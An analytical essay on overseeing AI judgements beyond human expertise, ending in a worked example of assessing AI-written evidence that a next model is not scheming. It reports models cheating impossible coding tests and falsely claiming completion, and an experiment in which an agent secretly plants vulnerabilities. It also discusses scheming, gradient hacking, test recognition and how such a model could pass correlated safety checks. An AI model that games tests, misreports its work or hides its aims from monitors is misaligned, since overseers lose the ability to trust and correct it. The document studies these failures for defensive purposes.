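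The guarantee also requires that the source and target share a labelling function and that H contain the correct rule. In the example of the odd and even numbers, suppose H contains only threshold rules, which don't include the correct one. With 1,000 numbers in each regime, the threshold rules that fit the source data disagree on only one target input, the number 0. Rejectron therefore abstains on almost nothing and gets at least 99.9% of the target wrong. If H instead contains every possible rule, Rejectron finds one that disagrees with h on all the even numbers, so it abstains on the whole target.

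Less extreme failures also hurt performance. Suppose the best rule in H is wrong on up to 1% of inputs in each regime. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, whatever the learner does, its error rate on the target plus its abstention rate on the source can then reach about 10%, the square root of 1%, ignoring constants.

Examining many target inputs together helps oversight, because a judge that considers each answer separately has no defence against an AI that finds one persuasive false argument and produces hundreds of variations of it. Goldwasser and colleagues imitated this with handwritten letters, by finding some that a classifier misclassified and repeating them many times in the test set. Methods that do not use the unlabelled test data must fail here, while Rejectron can detect the suspicious cluster.

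In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) reach a similar guarantee with less demanding computation. They separate the inputs that h labels 1 from those it labels 0. Within each group, they train classifiers to pick out inputs that clearly come from the target, then abstain on those inputs. The separation matters because an argument may look ordinary among all arguments but unusual among the approved ones.

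### Calibrating how cautious to be

A team can also set the level of caution from a system's record. In *conformal calibration*, the team chooses a limit on the share of questions that the system may answer wrongly, then uses labelled questions to find a confidence threshold that keeps errors within that limit. The system abstains when its confidence is below the threshold. With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 1%, at most nine of the answers above the threshold may be wrong, because the team must count the next question as a possible tenth mistake in 1,000.

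*Pause and Reflect* (2026) applies this to AI reasoning and points out that a system that always abstains meets any such limit. The team should therefore also report how many questions the system answers. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses a related rule for groups of AI debaters. The group acts only if a single answer survives the calibrated test. Otherwise, it passes the surviving answers to a person.

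These guarantees assume that the labelled questions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as if someone had shuffled them together. If the labelled questions come from the source and the new one from the target, this assumption fails and the limit may not hold.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this assumption by adjusting the caution during use. An agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every action, and an action gets a larger penalty the more its scores differ from those of the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus caution times penalty. It then observes whether the action did harm (1) or not (0) and updates:

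new caution = old caution + step × (harm − limit)

With a step of 0.3 and a limit of 5%, a harmful action raises the caution by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Offsetting one harmful action takes 19 harmless ones, so in the long run at most about one action in 20 is harmful. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent has chosen.

They tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The quickest patch served as the fallback. Ten overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the patch and four random files.

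| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Limit of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Limit of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The limits held, but with the limit set at 5%, the system solved only half as many problems as it did without oversight. In place of exchangeability, the method assumes that a safe fallback exists and that someone finds out whether each action did harm. Delays and random errors in these reports do little damage, but systematic errors matter more. If reviewers notice only 70% of harmful actions, a 5% limit on the harm they notice allows about 7% in total. If they never notice a certain kind of harm, the system becomes less cautious while causing it.

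Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes because it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for a bug that someone can fix, but not for the release of a dangerous system.

### Buying target labels

Nobody can label target questions easily, but a team may be able to settle a few with great effort, for example by having several experts study one argument for months or by running a long experiment. The team can use the answers as labels for training or for an audit.

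For training, Ben-David and colleagues analysed in *A theory of learning from different domains* how to mix a few target labels with many source labels. The learner minimises a weighted average of the two errors:

a · (error on target labels) + (1 − a) · (error on source labels)

A larger weight a makes the difference between the regimes matter less, but makes the result depend more on a small sample. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far the learner's target error exceeds that of the best rule in H is

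√v · √(a²/m + (1 − a)²/M) + (1 − a) · (d + λ)

for m target labels, M source labels and VC dimension v. The table uses v = 10, M = 10,000 and d + λ = 0.2. With source labels alone, the result is 23%.

| Target labels | Target labels alone | Best mixture | Best weight a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 23% | 4% |
| 200 | 22% | 21% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A few dozen target labels hardly improve the guarantee. Once there are more than v/(d + λ)² target labels (250 here), source labels only do harm, however many there are. In the paper's example, which uses figures close to those from its experiments on product reviews, the threshold was about 3,130.

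Choosing the best weight requires a value for λ, which is unknown. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. An audit needs no assumption about d or λ because it measures the target error directly. If a system is wrong on 1% of target questions, the chance that it answers n randomly chosen ones correctly is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 correct answers in a row therefore rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

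| Mistakes found in the audit | Answers needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers. If a team of experts needs three months to settle one safety argument, settling even 300 such arguments would take 75 team-years.

An audit assumes that the sample is random and that the experts eventually reach the right verdict. Both assumptions can fail together, because the questions experts can settle are probably the easier ones. If they can't settle 60 of 300 sampled questions, about a fifth of the target remains unaudited, and the system could be wrong on all of it. A team should also draw a new sample after each round of training, since training changes the answers.

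For most schemes, I'd expect audits to be a better use of scarce target labels than training.

Training on a few hundred labels changes the guarantee only a little, but an audit using the same number of labels can reveal that a scheme has failed.

### Using a mechanical checker

For some questions, a computer program can supply the label. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the AI-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Both proofs have highly reliable labels, even though no person had found either one.

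A proof checker doesn't need overlap, because it applies the same fixed rules to every step, however unfamiliar the subject. Apart from the soundness of the checker itself, what people have to assume is that the formal statement says what they meant. 3-SAT shows how easily it might not. The problem asks whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves three of them. Compare two claims:

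- There is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT quickly for every n.
- For every n, there is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT quickly for that n.

The first claim refutes the hypothesis, but the second is trivial, because for any given n there are only finitely many lists of conditions, so a program can store all the answers and look them up. Lean would accept a correct proof of either claim, so a person has to check which one the file contains.

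Checking the statement is a much smaller task than reading the proof. Even the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, plus the definitions it relies on. People can test definitions by deriving familiar facts from them, and should check that the assumptions don't contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. They should also settle on the statement before the AI starts work, because an AI that chooses its own statement can choose one that is easier to prove.

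The same gap between statement and intent occurs in software. Suppose a machine-checked proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof is valuable, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure, so someone who needs those covered has to ask for that.

Most judgement tasks have no such checker because nobody can write the formal statement to be proved. For "this model is safe to release", someone would have to define every unacceptable outcome and describe the model, its users and their surroundings in formal terms. A proof would then apply only to that description, and people would still have to judge whether the description was accurate. Parts of a safety argument may be suitable for proof, such as a claim that a program can reach the internet only through one monitored channel.

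### Advancing in small steps

If the target is too far from the source, a team may be able to reach it through intermediate regimes. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) studies a simple method of this kind.

1. Train a classifier on labelled source data.
2. Let it label inputs from a slightly different regime.
3. Train a new classifier on those labels.
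4. Repeat until the target.

They tested it by having a classifier identify the sitter's gender in American high-school portraits. Trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935, the classifier was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Letting it label the later photographs and retraining it on those labels raised accuracy to 77%. Repeating this step by step through the years in between raised it to 84%. A newer method in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reached 87.6% on the same collection. In a test on rotated digits, removing the intermediate regime hurt performance more than any other change.

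The source and target need not overlap, but the method assumes that every regime along the way has a simple rule that separates the two labels by some margin, that each shift is small compared with that margin, and that the proportion of each label stays the same. Errors can multiply even when these assumptions hold. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which a classifier's loss (a smoothed version of the error rate) rises from 1% to at least 32% over twelve steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

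Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that adds errors instead of multiplying them. For T steps with n inputs each, and an average distance Δ between neighbouring regimes, the target error is at most roughly

source error + T · Δ + T/√n + 1/√(n · T)

ignoring constants and logarithms. With a source error of 1%, Δ of 1%, a million inputs per step and twelve steps, this is about 14%. The bound also implies that there is a best number of steps, since too many let sampling errors pile up. But Δ measures the distance between inputs together with their correct labels. A team that has only unlabelled inputs can't measure it, so it has to assume that the correct labels change little from one step to the next.

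With more structure, the error need not grow. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) considers two bell-shaped clusters of inputs, one for each label, on opposite sides of a central point. If each cluster's centre is always at least nine standard deviations from that point and the regime never shifts by more than three standard deviations at a time, the paper's method keeps the error below about 1.1% after any number of steps. Larger shifts could let the clusters swap places unnoticed, and every label would then be wrong.

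AI developers have a plan in which each generation of AI helps people check the next. Suppose the first generation's verdicts are wrong 0.1% of the time. After nine more generations, the error rate would exceed 50% if it doubled each time, but would be 4.6% if it rose by half a percentage point each time. Without labels from the later generations, nobody can tell which is happening, so the plan needs an audit at every step, not only at the end. Those audits take time, and developers would have to hold back a new model whenever the jump from the last one was too large.

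Each step must also introduce questions that differ only slightly from the earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues found that the method did not help when they moved towards the target by mixing in more and more target photographs. Each mixture resembled the one before it, but every new photograph was still very different from the old ones. A team makes the same mistake if it adds 10% superhuman questions to its tests, then 20%, instead of using questions of intermediate kinds.

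### Looking inside the model

When g and g′ fit all the labels, a team can try to find out which of them a model has learned by examining its internal workings. This is the aim of *interpretability* research. To exclude the rule "give the answer people would approve", it would have to establish that

- the model represents whether an answer is correct separately from whether people would approve it;
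- its verdict depends on the first, so that changing that representation changes the verdict while changing the other does not;
- the same mechanism produces its verdicts on target questions.

Researchers can test the first two points on questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers are known. The third is another transfer assumption, because a model could use one mechanism for familiar questions and a different one for the rest. Researchers can check whether the same internal components are active on target questions, but they must assume that those components mean the same thing there.

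Current tools fall well short of this. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

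One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic uses to train Claude to put its internal activity into readable text. An autoencoder compresses data into a form from which a second network can reconstruct it. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the text is true as people would understand it. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to some entries to its contest.

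An imperfect tool can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a team thinks its AI judge is equally likely to be honest or an imitator, and it has a tool that flags 80% of imitators and 10% of honest judges. If the tool doesn't flag the judge, the chance that it is an imitator falls from 50% to about 18%. That result is useful alongside an audit, but the remaining risk is too high to rely on the tool alone. The error rates also come from tests on models that researchers already knew were honest or imitators, perhaps because they had deliberately trained them that way. A judge that became an imitator in ordinary training may differ internally from those models, so the error rates may not apply to it.

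### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the team can still obtain. The team can combine several responses, for example by abstaining on the least familiar questions and auditing a sample of the rest.

| Situation | Response | New assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the target resembles the source | Abstain on the rest | The correct rule is in H and is the same in both regimes | Unanswered questions, possibly nearly all |
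| Harm is bearable and soon visible, and a safe fallback exists | Adjust caution during use | People notice the harm, and the fallback is safe | Some harm, and less useful work |
| Experts can settle a random sample of target questions | Audit about 300 answers | Their final verdicts are right | Months or years of expert time |
| People can state the claim formally | Require a machine-checked proof | The statement says what they meant | Formalising it, which is rarely possible for judgements |
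| Intermediate regimes exist | Advance in small steps, with an audit at each | Correct labels change little at each step | Delay at every step |
| Two rules fit all the labels | Examine the model's internal workings | The tools read the model correctly on target questions | Research that is not yet reliable enough to stand alone |
| None of the above | Do not rely on the answer | People can manage without it | The benefit of using the AI for that question |

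## Worked example of judging AI-written evidence that the next AI is safe

Suppose a developer must decide whether its next AI model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing its own aims, before deploying it. Copies of the current model do most of the research on this question, and people read the results. Bowkis and colleagues analyse this plan and call its final product an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, given all the evidence. The assessment could be a structured argument, a risk report or one expert's judgement. The estimate should be calibrated, so that of all the models given a 99% chance of being safe, about 99% are. If the next model will also do research, the assessment has to cover whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the model that follows it.

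Bowkis and colleagues assume that the current model is not sabotaging the work. They argue that the plan can still fail because it includes *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a test result implies about a model's real aims, combining many results that may share the same mistake, and choosing which research to do.

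The assessment checks whether the next model is safe. Its evidence comes from the current model's research, and people trained that model partly on their own verdicts, so the assessment also depends on that training signal.

### The two regimes

The source regime is past research questions, such as whether a certain honesty test measured honesty, or whether a training method that worked on a small model also worked on a larger one. Later experiments settled these questions, so people can label them reliably. The target regime is judgements about a more capable model, such as how much a good score on that honesty test should reassure anyone.

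A single paper can contain both kinds of question. An assessor can easily check whether its code runs, but interpreting what the model did takes judgement. The assessor should therefore sort questions, rather than whole papers, into regimes.

The share of target questions grows as agents begin to devise their own metrics and write the assessments. If an agent's metric is flawed, the flaw affects all later research that optimises for that metric.

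### Overlap

Most past research studied models whose misbehaviour was easy to catch, because they often wrote down their intentions or acted in obviously deceptive ways. The next model may do neither. It may also have strategies that earlier models lacked, such as *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates its own training.

Suppose half the judgements in the assessment concern a model that can recognise tests without saying so, but only 1% of past research questions do. The weight ratio C is then at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Even if reviewers were wrong on only 1% of past questions, the overlap bound would allow them to be wrong on 50% of the new ones.

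Leaving the model's ability to recognise tests out of the description might restore overlap, but it would be hard to defend because that ability affects what the test results mean.

### Whether approval tracks correctness

Human researchers make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to find.

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
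- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Models can also recognise authorship from subtle clues, so information may leak in ways that no reviewer would think to check.
- Agents share weights, training processes and data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
- Agents produce a lot of research quickly. Reviewers may have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence can hide more complicated connections between results.
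- Some arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

These are arguments rather than measurements, but there is some evidence that models misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

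A case from the summer of 2026 was harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff discovered the missing set only while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. A reviewer who read only the search results could not have noticed the gap. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This found no further incidents of similar or worse severity, but it again relied on Claude to recognise them.

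The assessor can measure how informative approval is by giving reviewers AI-written papers on questions that have since been settled. If they approve 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, a sound paper is three times as likely to be approved as an unsound one. If further training on approval raises the second figure to 60%, that ratio falls to 1.5, so the team needs to repeat the measurement after each round of training.

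### Training agents on a substitute task

People can't grade judgements about scheming reliably, so a developer might train the research agents on a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to grade, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments. The three claims that Bowkis and colleagues make about proxies for honesty tests, described earlier, apply here too. Agents that predict well must also be good at judging whether a model will scheme, this link must still hold when the agents move to real research, and they must still perform well there.

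To support the link, the developer needs either a theory that reliably predicts how training generalises or a better way to grade the real task. Debate and other forms of decomposition might provide better grading, but some of the parts would still be hard to judge. One part might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a model that nobody misaligned on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are connected.

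### Combining ten papers

In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, agents write ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading, even if the agents ran every experiment correctly.

Suppose each paper is 3 to 1 evidence for safety, meaning its result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. For simplicity, assume that a model that isn't scheming passes every paper's test, and that a scheming model passes any one test with probability 1/3.

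If the papers are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. Together, the papers then favour safety by about 59,000 to 1.

Now suppose all ten papers depend entirely on the same premise, such as that a scheming model can't recognise a test. A scheming model that can recognise one test recognises them all, so it passes either all ten tests or none. It passes all ten with probability 1/3, so the papers together favour safety by 3 to 1, the same as one paper alone.

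In an intermediate case, there is a 10% chance that a scheming model can recognise the tests and pass all ten. Otherwise, the results are independent. For each paper on its own still to favour safety by 3 to 1, a scheming model that can't recognise tests must pass each one with a probability of about 26%, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26 ≈ 1/3. It then passes all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26^10 ≈ 0.1

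so the papers favour safety by about 10 to 1. The last column of the table assumes that, before reading them, the assessor put the chance of scheming at 10%.

| Connection between the papers | Combined odds for safety | Remaining chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 to 1 | 0.0002% |
| 10% chance that a scheming model passes all ten | 10 to 1 | 1.1% |
| One premise decides every result | 3 to 1 | 3.6% |

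In the intermediate case, the first four papers give odds of 9.6 to 1, and more papers of the same kind can't raise them above 10 to 1. One paper that doesn't depend on the premise would raise them to 30 to 1. For the original ten papers to reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need to believe that fewer than about 1 in 1,100 scheming models could get past all ten.

The figure of 3 to 1 for each paper is also a judgement. If the true figure is 1.5 to 1, ten independent papers give only 58 to 1.

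Shared premises are difficult to find. They can come from the agents, from biases that reviewers have in common, or from the research's own methods and concepts. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns gradient hacking, all the papers that assumed this was impossible fail together.

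The developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a few new papers that capture what the whole collection has established, so that people could read all of them. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and the new papers would be scored on how well it did. A high score would show that the new papers summarize the originals faithfully, but a faithful summary will also repeat any false premise the originals share.

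### A shared premise in a published assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real assessment of this general kind. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims. Claim 1 is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 is that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four lines of evidence support Claim 3: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, the details of how the current models were trained, and direct tests of their behaviour.

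These lines of evidence are not independent. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, much of the argument treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none, which works only if models can't hide misbehaviour. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. As an illustration, if each of the four lines has odds of 3 to 1, they multiply to 81 to 1 if they are independent, but only 9.6 to 1 if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could fool all four.

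That chance has to be estimated for a misaligned model, and it may be much higher than for a typical model. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a model's ability to recognise tests undermines the evidence far more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

Anthropic also used AI to check the assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude pointed out its own conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful, but objected that one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident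 from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

This review was useful, and its criticisms were specific enough for people to check. But Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so if it had been scheming, both the evidence and the review could have been misleading. Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low" to reflect uncertainty, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was sensible, because nobody can test the premise that Mythos 5 was not scheming.

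Outside reviewers are less likely to share the developer's mistakes, but they need access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the document. Such a review can find weak reasoning but not transcripts that a search has missed. METR had extensive non-public data when it reviewed another section, on the automation of AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

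### What a team can test now

Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of test questions with known answers. One is research completed after a model's training cutoff, so the model can't have learned the results. A team can give an agent the notes, code and intermediate documents from such a project and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there is more completed research to test them on. The other is tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching.

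| Step in the assessment | Test available now | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' approval tracks correctness | Reviewers judge AI-written papers on settled questions | Whether they do as well when the concepts are new |
| Skill on the training proxy carries over | Agents trained on different proxies judge completed research | Whether it carries over to research on a more capable model |
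| Agents combine connected evidence correctly | Agents forecast sets of related events with known outcomes | Whether they recognise what the ten papers have in common |
| The oversight scheme improves verdicts | Non-experts use it and experts grade the results | Whether it corrects mistakes that experts share |
| The next model is not scheming | None | The whole question |

A team can also have one agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers while reviewers with AI help try to find them. This shows which mistakes the reviewers miss, but only among those the agent planted.

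Few projects are likely to be suitable. If an agent reaches the right conclusion on 36 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 76% to 97%. That precision is enough to reject a poor method, but not to support a claim that the agent is wrong less than 1% of the time.

### The case for optimism

Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a source of the hope that training models on a growing number of checkable tasks will give them good judgement on tasks that can't be checked. They reply that models write well because people can judge writing. This weakens the evidence for broad generalisation but does not show that it won't happen. The tests on completed research could provide better evidence either way.

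In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith gives a different argument for optimism, which is that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, and people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Carlsmith is less confident about other kinds of alignment research. Carlsmith's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore partly about how much of a safety assessment is normal science. Running an experiment on the current model usually is, but deciding what the experiment implies about a model that may be hiding its aims is much less so.

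Science also corrects its mistakes over time, and safety research might do the same. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this has worked well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in fields such as psychology. Researchers may correct a mistake about scheming only after the developer has deployed the model.

Anthropic's August report corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as very low without considering that filters were off for outside contractors. They had been off for eleven months. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, so the correction came in time. It might have come too late if the undetected problem had been a scheming model with access to the company's systems.

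In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) respond to the problem by giving AI agents work that benchmarks can score, so that no fallible reviewer has to decide whether a fix works. For each of ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, it beat the best human idea, although the researchers couldn't revise theirs and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Optimising for a single benchmark did not generalise, so the choice of benchmarks mattered. Developers can use agents this way now, and it may make the next model safer, but somebody still has to judge whether fixing ten measurable faults makes scheming less likely.

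### The verdict

Suppose the developer's ten papers all assume that a scheming model can't recognise the tests. The reviewers did well on completed research, and the developer reports odds of 59,000 to 1. An assessor might write:

The developer should not deploy the next model on this evidence. Reviewers with a good record on completed research found no serious mistake in any of the ten papers, but a scheming model that could recognise the tests would pass all of them. If there is a 10% chance that a scheming model could do this, the results are about 10 times as likely if the model is not scheming. They would reduce a 10% initial chance of scheming to about 1%, which is too high for a model that will have access to the developer's training systems. Both 10% figures are judgements, and better evidence could change either of them a lot. More papers of the same kind would not help. The developer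 should train a model to hide its aims and see whether it passes all ten tests. If it does, the papers deserve very little weight. If it fails, that is some evidence that the tests can catch a scheming model, although a model that came to scheme by itself might hide its aims better. The developer should also look for evidence that would still count if the model can recognise tests. Two independent results, each three times as likely if the model is not scheming, would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. An outside evaluator should have access to the transcripts and data as well as the papers. Until this work is complete, the developer should use the model only for tasks where people can check the output and reverse any harm, and should not let it help to assess its successor.
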